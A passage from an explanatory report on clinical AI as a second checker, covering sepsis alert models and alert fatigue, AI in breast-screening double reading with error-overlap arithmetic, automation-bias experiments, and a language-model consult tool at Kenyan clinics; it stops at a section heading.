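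Sepsis occurred in 7% of the stays. In an editorial on the study, Habib (2021) reports that the model flagged 33% of patients with sepsis (its sensitivity) and correctly left 83% of those without it unflagged (its specificity). At these rates, in 1,000 stays, 70 patients would have sepsis and the model would flag 23 of them (70 × 0.33). It would also flag 158 of the 930 patients without sepsis (930 × 0.17). Staff would therefore get 181 alerts, about one in eight of them correct, and 47 patients with sepsis would go unflagged. There are so many false alarms mainly because most patients do not have sepsis.

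Epic disputed the finding. According to a statement in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, the disagreement was over how to define sepsis. Epic had identified it from billing codes, which the Michigan researchers considered too imprecise and not what matters to patients.

Another problem was that the model's inputs included antibiotic orders. A doctor who orders antibiotics may already suspect sepsis, so a high score after the order may only reflect that suspicion. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, a commentary from October 2026, reports that the first model's success at picking out high-risk patients fell from 87% to 63% when researchers used only data from before clinicians suspected sepsis. It fell to 53%, close to guesswork, when they used only data from before anyone ordered a blood culture. This is a clear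 case of error overlap, because the model fails on the patients whom doctors have also missed, and a second checker would be most useful for those patients. Duke's model also uses signs of clinicians' suspicion, such as antibiotics and lactate tests, so a good accuracy figure for it does not show whether it can identify patients whom clinicians have missed.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. By August 2025, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, and more than 100 organisations were still using the first. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated the new version on 227,091 hospital visits and stays at four health systems. It compared the sites at thresholds that caught 60% of septic patients. The table converts these figures, and the earlier ones from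 Michigan, to counts per 1,000 visits or stays.

| Site and version | Patients with sepsis | True alerts | False alerts | Septic patients missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan, version 1 | 70 | 23 | 158 | 47 |
| Michigan, version 2 | 41 | 25 | 163 | 16 |
| Oregon, version 2 | 64 | 38 | 112 | 26 |
| Emory (Atlanta), version 2 | 35 | 21 | 58 | 14 |
| MetroHealth (Cleveland), version 2 | 18 | 11 | 39 | 7 |

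The first row is not strictly comparable with the rest because the later study also counted people who only visited the emergency department. A fairer test runs both versions on the same patients at the same sensitivity. In that test, 7% to 14% of the first version's alerts were correct, depending on the site, compared with 13% to 26% of the second version's. The second version is clearly better, though most of its alerts are still false.

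The score threshold that caught 60% of septic patients was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory. A hospital that copied another's threshold could get a flood of alerts or hardly any. The counts for the second version also leave out people who met the sepsis criteria within an hour of arrival, before a blood count was available, because Epic advises against using its scores for these patients. They made up 30% of all septic patients at Michigan. Software could do little to warn of sepsis in someone who arrives with it, but a manager who reads "60% sensitivity" may not realise that the figure excludes so many patients.

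The second version also seems largely to have stopped relying on signs that doctors already suspected sepsis. Wong and colleagues found that its accuracy dropped only slightly when they counted just the scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture. Among the patients it caught, it was typically 1.4 to 7.1 hours ahead of the clinicians, depending on which of the four sites they were at. Dutta and colleagues, who ran the model silently on 198,494 hospital visits and stays in Massachusetts, found more mixed results. Under the definition of sepsis most common in research, its ability to rank patients changed little before orders for cultures and antibiotics, but fell from 89% to 75% before the first lactate order.

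Dutta and colleagues also show that whether an alert counts as false depends on the definition of sepsis. Sepsis occurred in 2.9% of their cases under the research definition and in 1.2% under the definition the federal government uses to grade hospitals. With thresholds set by the same statistical rule, 11.4% of flagged patients had sepsis under the research definition and 6.8% under the federal one. A nurse whose alert was false under one definition may therefore have been looking at a patient who had sepsis under the other.

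### Alert fatigue

When seven in eight alerts are false, a nurse who responds a little more slowly to each new one is learning correctly from experience, but the true alerts look the same as the false ones. The October 2026 commentary reports that staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of their sepsis alerts in 2023, though it attributes this partly to workload.

Counts per patient also understate the load. The Epic model rescores everyone every 15 minutes, so one patient can cross the threshold many times. On that basis, Wong and colleagues calculate that a hospital would have to deal with or silence 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case of sepsis in the following 12 hours. Silencing repeats for eight hours cuts the volume considerably but doesn't make the remaining alerts more accurate, so Wong and colleagues suggest having them screened by bedside nurses or in team meetings.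 As at Duke, this screening requires labour that automation was meant to save.

A better model would not remove the problem entirely. The University of Michigan switched off its Epic sepsis alerts in April 2020, a few weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses said they were getting too many. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* notes that even accurate alerts can disrupt care when staff are short. During the first wave, more than a quarter of patients in hospital with COVID-19 went to intensive care or died. Even correct alerts for only these patients would have been more than the available staff could respond to.

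Some hospitals don't let staff ignore alerts. In Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* (2026), Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse at a Kaiser Permanente hospital in California, estimates that about half of the alerts from a central monitoring team there are false. Hospital policy requires bedside staff to check every one. This helps keep them from missing a real alert, but it also pulls nurses away from patients they already know to be at high risk. Kaiser says that it tests these tools rigorously and that care teams still make the decisions.

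At UC Davis Health, also in California, nurses on a bone marrow transplant unit tried a chest sensor called BioButton, which tracked heart rate, temperature and breathing. Melissa Beebe, a nurse and union representative there, found its alerts vague. Managers had said it could help detect strokes caused by bleeding in the brain. She objected that the early signs of such a stroke are slurred speech, poor balance or trouble waking, none of which the sensor measured. The hospital dropped the device after about a year, saying its alerts offered no clear advantage over existing monitoring. That conclusion matched the nurses' complaint, but Beebe felt that managers had treated earlier questions as resistance to technology.

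### TREWS, COMPOSER and the question of lives saved

Two other systems have better results. The first is TREWS, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System, which researchers at Johns Hopkins University developed and five hospitals adopted. Its alerts go to the clinicians treating the patient, who review the evidence and confirm the alert if they agree. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports that at one 285-bed community hospital, TREWS replaced a simpler pop-up that appeared whenever a patient had two general signs of inflammation and one sign of a failing organ.

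The TREWS researchers monitored more than 590,000 patient encounters, and 6,877 of those patients met the criteria for sepsis. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*, a 2026 review, reports that mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower (18.7% in relative terms) when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours than when nobody did, after adjustment for recorded differences between the patients.

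However, nobody assigned patients to a quick or a slow response. A man with pneumonia and a high fever looks septic, so a doctor confirms his alert at once. A woman with advanced cancer and several possible explanations for her low blood pressure may wait longer, and she is more likely to die whatever the doctor does. Statistical adjustment can correct for these differences only as far as the record captures them. The bias could also run the other way if doctors respond to the sickest patients first. All these patients also had an alert, so even if the prompt response did save lives, the result would show the value of acting on an alert quickly, not what would have happened in a hospital without TREWS.

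Reviewers sometimes overlook this. The October 2026 commentary calls the research a "trial" that showed reduced mortality, and gives much of the credit to the nurses and intensive care doctors who helped design the system. That explanation is plausible and fits what happened at Duke. But TREWS and the Epic model also differ in their data, their targets and their hospitals' support, as the commentary acknowledges, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of good design.

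COMPOSER, the second system, runs in two emergency departments at the University of California, San Diego. It forecasts sepsis up to four hours ahead and alerts the patient's nurse, who evaluates the alert and contacts the doctor. Unlike most of these systems, which simply produce a score, it withholds a forecast when a patient's data look unlike anything in the training records, perhaps because of a typing error. Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, compared 6,217 septic patients from before and after its introduction, between January 2021 and April 2023. The team's later paper, *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system*, reports a 17% relative fall in hospital deaths from sepsis.

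A before-and-after comparison can show whether patients do better once the system arrives, which is what hospitals care about, but it cannot separate the software's effect from everything else that changed. The study began in the middle of a pandemic, and COMPOSER was introduced as part of a wider effort to improve care in those departments. Training, new routines and management attention could each have saved lives. Randomly assigning hospitals to use the system or go without it would spread such influences across both groups.

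*Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a 2025 review, included 11 studies, but only three looked at what happened after an alert reached real staff, and only one of those was randomised. In that trial, at a single centre in Thailand, 68% of septic patients received antibiotics within an hour of arrival when staff had the alerts, compared with about 60% under usual care. This is good evidence that alerts speed up treatment, but weaker evidence that they improve survival, because earlier antibiotics help only patients who have a bacterial infection and would otherwise have waited too long.

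The developers of COMPOSER have since added a language model. When the risk score is in an uncertain range, the language model evaluates 19 possible diagnoses, including conditions that resemble sepsis. If this works, it will take over some of the sifting that nurses now do. It would be only a partly independent check, since it depends on what clinicians have already put in the record.

CONCERN, a tool related to sepsis alerts, predicts deterioration of any kind from patterns in how nurses document their observations. An uneasy nurse tends to check on a patient more often, and the record shows it. University of Colorado Anschutz's *Nurses power AI model to improve care of hospitalized patients* reports that in a randomised study the tool gave up to 42 hours' earlier warning and survival was better with it, though this is an announcement from an institution that helped develop the tool. Critics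 faulted Epic's first sepsis model for picking up what clinicians already suspected. CONCERN uses that suspicion deliberately, because the nurse who has it and the doctor who can order treatment are different people. The alert may therefore help a doctor who didn't know the nurse was worried, even though it is no use to the nurse.

### The nurse who would not give the fluids

Sepsis alerts can also do harm when everyone responds promptly. A March 2025 Associated Press report by Matthew Perrone describes a case at a Dignity Health hospital in Henderson, Nevada. Euronews (*As AI reshapes patient care, human nurses are pushing back*, 2025) and Manila Bulletin (*As AI nurses reshape hospital care, human nurses are pushing back*) carried the report, and Scientific American later gave a fuller account of the case.

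Adam Hart, an experienced nurse, was helping out in the emergency department when an ambulance brought in an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure. While he listened to the crew's report, a sepsis flag appeared in the hospital's computer system. The charge nurse told him to take the woman to a room, measure her vital signs and start intravenous fluids, as the protocol required. When Hart examined her, he saw a dialysis catheter below her collarbone. Her failing kidneys could not clear extra fluid, so a large dose might end up in her lungs. When he explained this, the charge nurse told him to go ahead because of the alert, and he refused.

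A doctor overheard the argument and stepped in. According to Scientific American, the doctor ordered dopamine, a drug that raises blood pressure without adding volume, instead of the fluids. The Associated Press says that the patient received a slow infusion of fluids, and does not mention an outright refusal. Both accounts rest mainly on Hart's memory, and the hospital declined to discuss the case. They agree that Hart objected because of the patient's kidneys, that his superior told him to follow the protocol, and that the treatment changed only when a doctor intervened.

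Neither account names the software or its inputs, so it is unclear whether its data included her dialysis. But the alert carried no warning about it, and Hart could see the catheter. The alert may well have been right that the woman had sepsis. A sepsis score estimates whether a patient has or will develop the condition, while her catheter was relevant to whether she could tolerate the standard treatment. The mistake was in the hospital's protocol, which turned a flag into an order for fluids, so a more accurate model would not have fixed it.

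Hart met all four conditions for detecting the error. He could see the catheter, he knew what fluid does to a dialysis patient, he was examining her at the time, and he was judging from the patient herself while the charge nurse was relying on the alert. The nurse at UCSF who gave the 38½ tablets also had doubts, but she could explain away the strange dose. Hart was sure enough to refuse because he could see the catheter and any emergency nurse would recognise the danger.

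Even so, his refusal could only stop the fluids. The woman's blood pressure was still dangerously low, and a nurse in his position could not choose another drug. He needed somebody with the authority to change the order, but the person directly above him was insisting on it. The two-challenge rule that Yuh and colleagues recommend assumes that there is someone to escalate to, and in Henderson that person happened to be standing nearby. At Duke, a doctor has to confirm every case before treatment begins, so a patient like this one would reach a doctor without anyone having to defy an instruction.

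The charge nurse's position deserves some sympathy. Protocols exist because delay kills septic patients and because busy staff forget things, as the figures from Duke before Sepsis Watch show. If every doubt halted treatment until a doctor was free, some patients would die waiting. Scientific American reports that nobody in the case acted in bad faith. The protocol made it safer for staff to obey, and the nurse who questioned it risked looking insubordinate. National Nurses United, the largest nurses' union in the United States, is campaigning for its members to have a say in how hospitals use AI and to be protected from discipline when they disregard automated advice.

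That protection would make it easier for a nurse to refuse, but it would not get the patient the right drug. A hospital can write exceptions into the protocol for foreseeable groups, such as dialysis patients, and send their alerts straight to a doctor. For exceptions nobody foresaw, it can name a doctor on each shift whom any nurse may call about an alert, bypassing the charge nurse if necessary.

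## Breast screening: two readers and an AI system

In the Nevada emergency department, a nurse's objection changed the treatment only because a doctor happened to overhear it. Breast screening in much of Europe relies less on chance, because two radiologists read every mammogram (an X-ray of the breast) and any case they disagree on goes to a meeting. European guidelines recommend this practice, called double reading, which is much older than current AI tools. However, *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*, a 2026 paper, notes that several countries have too few breast radiologists to sustain it easily. Screening programmes therefore hope that AI can take over some of the reading without more cancers being missed.

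### How double reading catches mistakes

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes the German programme. Each woman has four images taken, two of each breast, and two radiologists read them independently. If either sees something suspicious, both discuss the case with a head radiologist at a consensus conference. If the suspicion remains, the programme recalls the woman for further tests, such as an ultrasound.

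Both readers have access to the same images and know what a cancer looks like, but their attention is harder to guarantee. Radiologists read hundreds of images a week, and only about six women in a thousand turn out to have cancer, so a second reading gives each image another chance of a careful look. The second reader adds little new perspective, because the two have much the same training and look at the same images. Keeping them from seeing each other's verdicts at least prevents the second reader from simply repeating the first reader's verdict.

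A case goes to the conference if either reader finds it suspicious, so a woman with cancer is sent home without a conference only if both readers miss it. But either reader can also raise a false alarm, which the conference then has to identify.

Double reading still misses many cancers. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* cites detection rates of about 70% to 72% for the German programme between 2011 and 2016. Most of the rest are interval cancers, which are found between a normal screening result and the next screening. They make up around 30% of cancers in screened women, according to *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening*. Some grow so fast that they weren't yet there at screening, and others don't show up on a mammogram. Another checker can help only with cancers that were visible but overlooked.

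### When two checkers miss the same cancer

How much a second reader helps depends on error overlap as well as on accuracy. If one reader misses a share p₁ of cancers and the other a share p₂, the chance that both miss the same cancer is:

p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The product p₁p₂ is the chance that both readers miss a cancer if their misses are unrelated. The correlation between their misses, r, is 0 if a miss by one reader doesn't change the chance of a miss by the other, and 1 if they always miss the same cancers. Multiplying r by the square root, which is the product of the two standard deviations, gives the extra chance of a double miss due to this correlation.

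If each reader misses 20 of 100 cancers, p₁p₂ is 0.04 and the square root is 0.16. When r is 0, both readers miss the same 4 cancers. When r is 0.5, both miss the same 12 (0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.12). When r is 1, both miss the same 20, so the second reader catches no cancers that the first missed.

A less accurate checker can therefore be the better partner. If a checker misses 30 cancers in 100, but those misses have a correlation of only 0.1 with the first reader's, the two together miss about 8 in 100. The pair of more accurate readers, whose misses have a correlation of 0.5, together miss 12.

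Norwegian data give some idea of how often radiologists and AI detect the same cancers. *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* covers 1,254 cancers. Double reading had found 949 of them and missed the other 305, which appeared as interval cancers. An AI system rated the screening mammograms from 1 to 10. It gave the top score to 880 of the cancers that the radiologists had found, but to only 122 of the interval cancers.

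If any score below 10 counts as a miss, the AI missed 252 cancers, 183 of which the radiologists had also missed. If the misses had been unrelated, only about 61 would have been shared. The formula gives a correlation of about 0.56 for these counts. Part of that correlation comes from cancers that no reader could have seen on the images, so it overstates how similar the radiologists and the AI are. Still, nobody could have inferred the overlap from the AI's accuracy. At the same false alarm rate as the first radiologist, the AI had almost the same sensitivity (68.3% against 68.6%).

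A more accurate version does not necessarily reduce the overlap. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, a 2026 study also from Norway, compared two versions of one commercial model. The newer version gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists found at screening, up from 87.1%, but the share of interval cancers given that score barely changed, from 45.0% to 44.5%.

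### Three ways of adding AI

Three large studies used AI at different points in double reading. In Sweden's MASAI, the only randomised trial of the three, AI determines whether one or two radiologists read a mammogram. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues report its latest results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (2026). ScreenTrustCAD, at a Stockholm hospital, tested AI as a replacement for one of the two readers. Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues published the results in *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* (2023). Eisemann and colleagues ran PRAIM in Germany, and its main novelty is an alert that appears after a radiologist has called a case normal.

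| | MASAI | ScreenTrustCAD | PRAIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 105,934 | 55,581 | 461,818 |
| Design | Randomised | Two radiologists and AI read every case | Radiologists chose when to use AI |
| Cancers found per 1,000, with AI and without | 6.4 and 5.0 | 4.7 and 4.5 | 6.7 and 5.7 |
| Recalls per 1,000, with AI and without | 22 and 20 (first 80,033 women) | 28.0 and 29.3 | 37.4 and 38.3 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000, with AI and without | 1.55 and 1.76 | Design cannot compare them | Not yet published |

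### MASAI: one reader for most women

The MASAI software scores each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist reads examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. According to Lund University, where the trial's leaders work, the software also marked suspicious areas on the images for the radiologists. The trial tested the sorting and the marks together, so its results do not show the effect of each.

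The arrangement reduced the reading workload by 44% and found 29% more cancers, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper. Recalls rose slightly in an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, gives the false-positive rate in that analysis as 1.5% in both groups.

Finding more cancers doesn't by itself show that screening has improved, because some cancers grow too slowly ever to cause illness. Gommers and colleagues therefore made interval cancers the main outcome, and decided in advance to accept the AI arrangement if its rate of interval cancers was at most 20% higher than with standard double reading. The rate was 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher, which meets that standard. The result does not establish that AI prevents interval cancers,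 although ecancer announced that AI "reduces the rate of breast cancer diagnosis by 12%" in the years after screening.

Sensitivity, the share of all cancers (including interval cancers) that screening found, rose from 73.8% to 80.5%, a statistically significant difference. Per 1,000 women, the AI group had about 1.4 more cancers found at screening but only about 0.2 fewer interval cancers. Chance may explain some of the mismatch. Otherwise, the rest of the extra cancers would either have turned up at the next screening or never have caused trouble. The expert panel favours the first, more hopeful explanation, because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. Fewer cancers in the AI group at the next screening round would support the panel's view.

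The obvious risk in this design is that a single reader will miss cancers a second would have caught, and the Norwegian data allow a rough estimate of how many. Of the 949 cancers found at screening there, 69 had a score below 10, and 21 of those had been flagged by only one of the two radiologists. If chance decides which of the two does the reading, a single reader would miss about half of the 21, or roughly 1% of the 949. That loss is small beside the 29% gain in MASAI. For a programme that adopts the sorting, the work saved would far outweigh the loss of second readings, provided that the scores stay as reliable as they were in the trial.

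### ScreenTrustCAD: the meeting that discounted the AI

At Capio Sankt Göran Hospital in Stockholm, two radiologists and an AI system from the South Korean company Lunit each read every examination without seeing the others' assessments. If any of the three flagged a case, two radiologists discussed it and could now see the AI's score and marks. Every woman's examination received all three readings, and Dembrower and colleagues worked out afterwards which cancers each combination of readers would have sent to the discussion.

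The three readers together found 269 cancers. Two radiologists without the AI would have found 250, so 19 came from the AI alone. The AI and the first radiologist would have found 261, because only the second radiologist flagged the other 8. Replacing the second radiologist with the AI would therefore have detected 19 additional cancers but missed 8. These figures are not enough to calculate the correlation in the formula, because nobody followed up the women whom all three readers passed as normal. For the same reason, the published results do not cover interval cancers. Even a later follow-up could not compare interval cancers between strategies, because every woman had all three readings.

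The AI and one radiologist together flagged 21% more examinations than two radiologists did, yet recalls fell by 4%. The discussions made the difference. DOTmed reports how often they led to a recall:

| Who flagged the examination | Share recalled |
|---|---|
| AI only | 4.6% |
| One radiologist only | 14.2% |
| AI and one radiologist | 38.6% |
| Both radiologists | 57.2% |

Diagnostic Imaging's *AI-Initiated Recalls After Screening Mammography Demonstrate Higher PPV for Breast Cancer* reports that recalls prompted by the AI were 85% more likely to prove to be cancer than recalls prompted by a single radiologist. The radiologists dismissed more than 95% of the cases that only the AI had flagged, so the few they recalled were probably the most convincing. Recalling more would have brought in weaker cases, so the higher rate doesn't show that the meetings should have trusted the AI more.

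Dembrower and colleagues suspect that the radiologists tended to dismiss these cases because they knew that two colleagues had already looked and seen nothing. If so, the study underestimates what the AI could find, and the result for one radiologist plus AI is less certain than it appears from the count of 261. In a hospital that had replaced one reader with AI, the radiologists at the meeting would know of only one colleague's normal verdict and might recall more women, with and without cancer.

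### PRAIM: an alert after the decision

PRAIM used software from the German company Vara at 12 screening sites. Several of the study's authors are from screening centres, and two are from Vara. The software tags examinations that look clearly normal, and the radiologist can see the tag in the worklist before opening the images. It also runs a safety-net check after the radiologist has decided. An alert appears only if the radiologist has called an examination normal but the model rates it as highly suspicious. The alert outlines the suspicious area, and the radiologist has to accept or reject the alert.

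Radiologists saw 2,233 of these alerts in 260,739 examinations, or fewer than one in a hundred. Alerts this rare are less likely to cause the fatigue that sepsis scores do. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of them, and 204 of those led to a cancer diagnosis, or about one in eleven of all alerts. Eisemann and colleagues write that screening would otherwise have missed these cancers, though in some cases the other radiologist might have flagged them.

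Radiologists rejected the other 1,156 alerts. Some of the women in these cases may have had cancer, and only follow-up over two to three years can show how many.

The overall gain of one cancer per 1,000 women depends on a statistical adjustment. Radiologists could decide case by case whether to use the AI software, and some used it for the examinations tagged as normal but switched to their usual software for the rest. They switched because the AI software lacked a useful zoom function for part of the study, and because colleagues with other software could not easily display its annotations at the consensus conference. This habit shifted cancers into the comparison group. Before adjustment, the detection rates were 6.4 per 1,000 in the AI group and 6.0 in the comparison group. Afterwards they were 6.7 and 5.7. The adjustment proved robust in several tests, but random assignment would have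 made it unnecessary.

More than half of the gain was in ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells confined to the milk ducts, which may or may not become dangerous. With AI, radiologists found 1.4 cases per 1,000 women, compared with 0.8 without it. For invasive cancers, the figures were 5.2 and 4.8, a difference that could be due to chance.

A different worry is that the normal tag reassures radiologists before they look at the examination. In the AI group, radiologists found 20 cancers among 154,891 examinations that the model had rated normal. In the comparison group, where they could not see the rating, they found 25 among 107,164. At that rate, radiologists in the AI group would have found about 36. They also spent a median of 16 seconds reading tagged examinations, compared with 30 seconds for those with neither a tag nor an alert.

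This looks like automation bias, but the evidence is weak. The numbers are small, and radiologists chose which examinations to read with the software. They also sent almost the same share of these cases to a consensus conference whether they could see the tag (5.2%) or not (5.1%), which would be unlikely if they had stopped looking. Even if the tag led radiologists to miss 16 cancers, the safety net found many more.

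### What wrong advice does to a reader

Trials in real programmes show how well readers and AI perform together, but they contain few cases in which the AI was wrong and someone knew it at the time. Experiments can supply such cases. In an early one, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

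| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists gave the wrong rating in more than half of the cases where the suggestion was wrong. The size of the drop calls for some caution, because correct suggestions may have widened it by raising the scores on the other mammograms. Also, an error of one step on the scale does not always change whether a woman is recalled, and a clinic would soon stop using a system that was wrong in 12 cases out of 40.

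Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, compared readers' performance with and without the output of a real AI system. Ten readers from the screening programme of Britain's National Health Service, with a median of 14 years' experience, judged 60 cases unaided. Six weeks later they judged the same cases with the AI's marks on the screen. For the 14 cancers that the AI had missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% unaided and 39% with the AI's output.

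The result directly measures how much the readers' errors overlap with the AI's. Suppose the AI misses 20 of 100 cancers. Readers who work alone miss 29% of those 20, so about 6 get past both. Readers who see the AI's output first miss 61% of them, so about 12 get past both. The AI's accuracy and the readers are the same in both cases, so the 6 or so additional missed cancers come from the greater overlap in errors.

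False alarms had the opposite effect, so wrong advice in this experiment did harm mainly when the AI left a cancer unmarked. On 14 cases without cancer that the AI had wrongly marked, the readers correctly cleared 21% without AI and 39% with it. The marks came with scores, some as low as 10 out of 100, and a low score may have reassured readers about an area that had worried them.

Cameras tracked the readers' eyes. On cancers that the AI had missed, the readers fixed their gaze slightly less often, 0.44 times a second instead of 0.47. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* calls the study a pilot and reports a median reading time of 34 seconds for cases with four or more marks and 25 seconds for cases with none. The readers always worked without AI first, and nearly a quarter of the cases were cancers that the AI had missed, far more than in ordinary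 screening.

In another eye-tracking experiment, *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), radiologists detected cancer more accurately with AI support. They spent more time looking at suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast. The improvement is compatible with the British findings, because marks draw the eye, which helps when the cancer is under a mark and hurts when it is somewhere else. Which effect is larger in a clinic depends on how often the AI misses a cancer that an unaided radiologist would have seen.

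### Before or after

A radiologist who sees the AI's output first forms an expectation before examining the image. The marks draw her attention to certain areas, and a breast without marks seems clear. She then begins to miss more of the same cancers as the software, which raises r in the formula even if her overall accuracy stays the same. Seifert and Hutchins foresaw the same trade-off in giving ships' bearing observers a compass display.

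Having the radiologist judge before she sees the AI's rating may not help much on its own. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a 2026 experiment by Filippo Pesapane of the European Institute of Oncology in Milan and his colleagues. Six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms, and the researchers secretly shifted 30% of the AI's ratings by one category. When the radiologists saw a wrong rating before deciding, they followed it 36.1% of the time. When they saw it afterwards, they abandoned a correct first judgement in 33.9% of cases.

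With six readers, a difference that small means little. Half of the mammograms showed cancer, so the rates don't apply to screening. But the experiment shows that people can give up a sound judgement after making it. Both rates fell to about 17% when the radiologists were given heatmaps showing which parts of the image had influenced the AI, though this was the last of three rounds and they had already seen the images twice.

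PRAIM's safety net avoids the most dangerous version of this problem. In the Milan experiment, a wrong rating could persuade a radiologist to drop a suspicion that was correct. The safety net gives no alert when a radiologist has already flagged a case, so it can only add suspicion. If the alert is wrong, the price is another discussion or an unnecessary recall. (The normal tag in the same software has no such protection, since it comes first and pushes towards reassurance.)

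Late advice can also do a lot of good. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a 2025 study of people reading other kinds of X-ray, compared their answers before and after they saw the AI's. Accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 when it was wrong (9.6 among students). The value of late advice depends on whether people go back to the image. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists sometimes changed a rating because the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked. When only their confidence changed, the main reason was that they trusted the AI more than themselves, and this kind of confidence does not improve the check.

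The main drawback of asking the radiologist first is the time it takes, because she has to read every image properly before the software can help. A programme that requires this of both readers gives up most of the 44% reduction in reading workload in MASAI. Alerts also take time, and in PRAIM the median examination with a safety-net alert took 99 seconds. A late warning helps only if radiologists reverse a decision that has already been made. Radiologists in PRAIM rejected just over half of their alerts, and those in Stockholm dismissed nearly all the cases that only the AI had flagged. An independent checker is there to catch what others miss, so it is of little use if radiologists discount its warnings because nobody else raised them.

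A programme could get some of both benefits by letting software sort the examinations, as in MASAI, but hiding its marks until the radiologist has recorded her verdict. The software would then show only the marks that add suspicion. No trial has tested this exact combination. It would keep much of the reduction in second readings, and evidence from PRAIM suggests that the late alerts would not overwhelm radiologists.

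### Who answers for a missed cancer

Under double reading, two doctors share the task responsibility for each mammogram, and the conference decides whether to recall the woman. MASAI's sorting leaves one doctor with that responsibility for most women. Dembrower and colleagues point out that reading by AI alone would leave many mammograms unseen by any doctor, which raises questions of medical responsibility. In their study, AI alone would have found 246 cancers, nearly as many as two radiologists, with 47% fewer recalls. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read the examinations tagged as normal in PRAIM, the reading workload would have fallen by 57% and detection would still have been higher than without AI. But the 20 women whose cancers radiologists found among those examinations would have received a normal result that no person had checked.

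The safety net also changes what an inquiry could discover. When two radiologists miss a cancer, the record usually shows two normal readings and no sign of doubt. If a radiologist rejects an alert and the woman later develops cancer, the record shows that a doctor overrode a correct warning, but not how many wrong alerts the doctor had rightly rejected before. A radiologist who expects others, perhaps a jury, to judge her by that record has a reason to accept alerts she believes are wrong, and women without cancer would then have unnecessary tests.

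In PRAIM, the vendor, Vara, was responsible for noticing whether the AI was getting worse. It monitored the software's predictions live, in line with the rules for devices already on the market, and updated the models three times. Dembrower and colleagues write that there were no quality assurance protocols for detecting and correcting a gradual decline in an AI system's performance. If the vendor does not do this work, the deployer must, because one radiologist sees too few cancers to notice a small decline.

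## Language models that check a clinician's decisions

The safety net in German breast screening checks one judgement, whether a mammogram looks normal. A language model can run the same kind of check on a whole consultation, from the patient's history to the prescription. Penda Health, a company with 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, built such a tool, AI Consult, into its electronic patient record. Most of Penda's patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a supervised year of practice. Clinical officers work alone in the consulting room, often with no senior colleague to ask.

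### How AI Consult works

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes two earlier attempts by Penda. In 2019 Penda began adding automatic reminders for some common conditions. These helped clinicians follow guidelines, but covered only a small share of the conditions they see. In 2024 it added a button that sent the clinician's notes to a language model for comment. Clinicians used it in only about 60% of visits, and often ignored correct advice. They also had to want a second opinion before they would press the button, so it was least useful for mistakes they didn't suspect.

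The current version, introduced in January 2025, runs automatically each time the clinician fills in one of five parts of the record (main complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis, medicines) and moves on to another. The record system sends everything written so far to OpenAI's GPT-4o, with instructions based on Kenyan guidelines. The reply takes under three seconds on average and consists of a colour, a reason and a suggested action. A green tick means no concerns. A yellow bell marks a moderate concern, which the clinician can open or ignore. A red alert is a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before going on, though she may keep her decision.

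Penda arrived at this timing by trial and error. It first tried running the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. Penda also made the severity rules more lenient, because early versions gave red alerts for real gaps in the patient's history that clinicians in a busy clinic could not have been expected to fill. Missing vital signs still trigger a red alert.

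Of the four conditions for detection, access is the tool's weak point, because the model receives only what the clinician types. It can point out an empty field but can't examine a patient. Michigan Public (2026) reports that a clinical officer named Njeri was examining an infant when she heard a whoosh through her stethoscope that suggested a heart defect. "That's something I would have missed on any other day," says Njeri, who credits AI Consult. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis. The software did not detect the murmur itself, so it must have prompted her to listen for it or to act on it.

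### Fewer errors in the records

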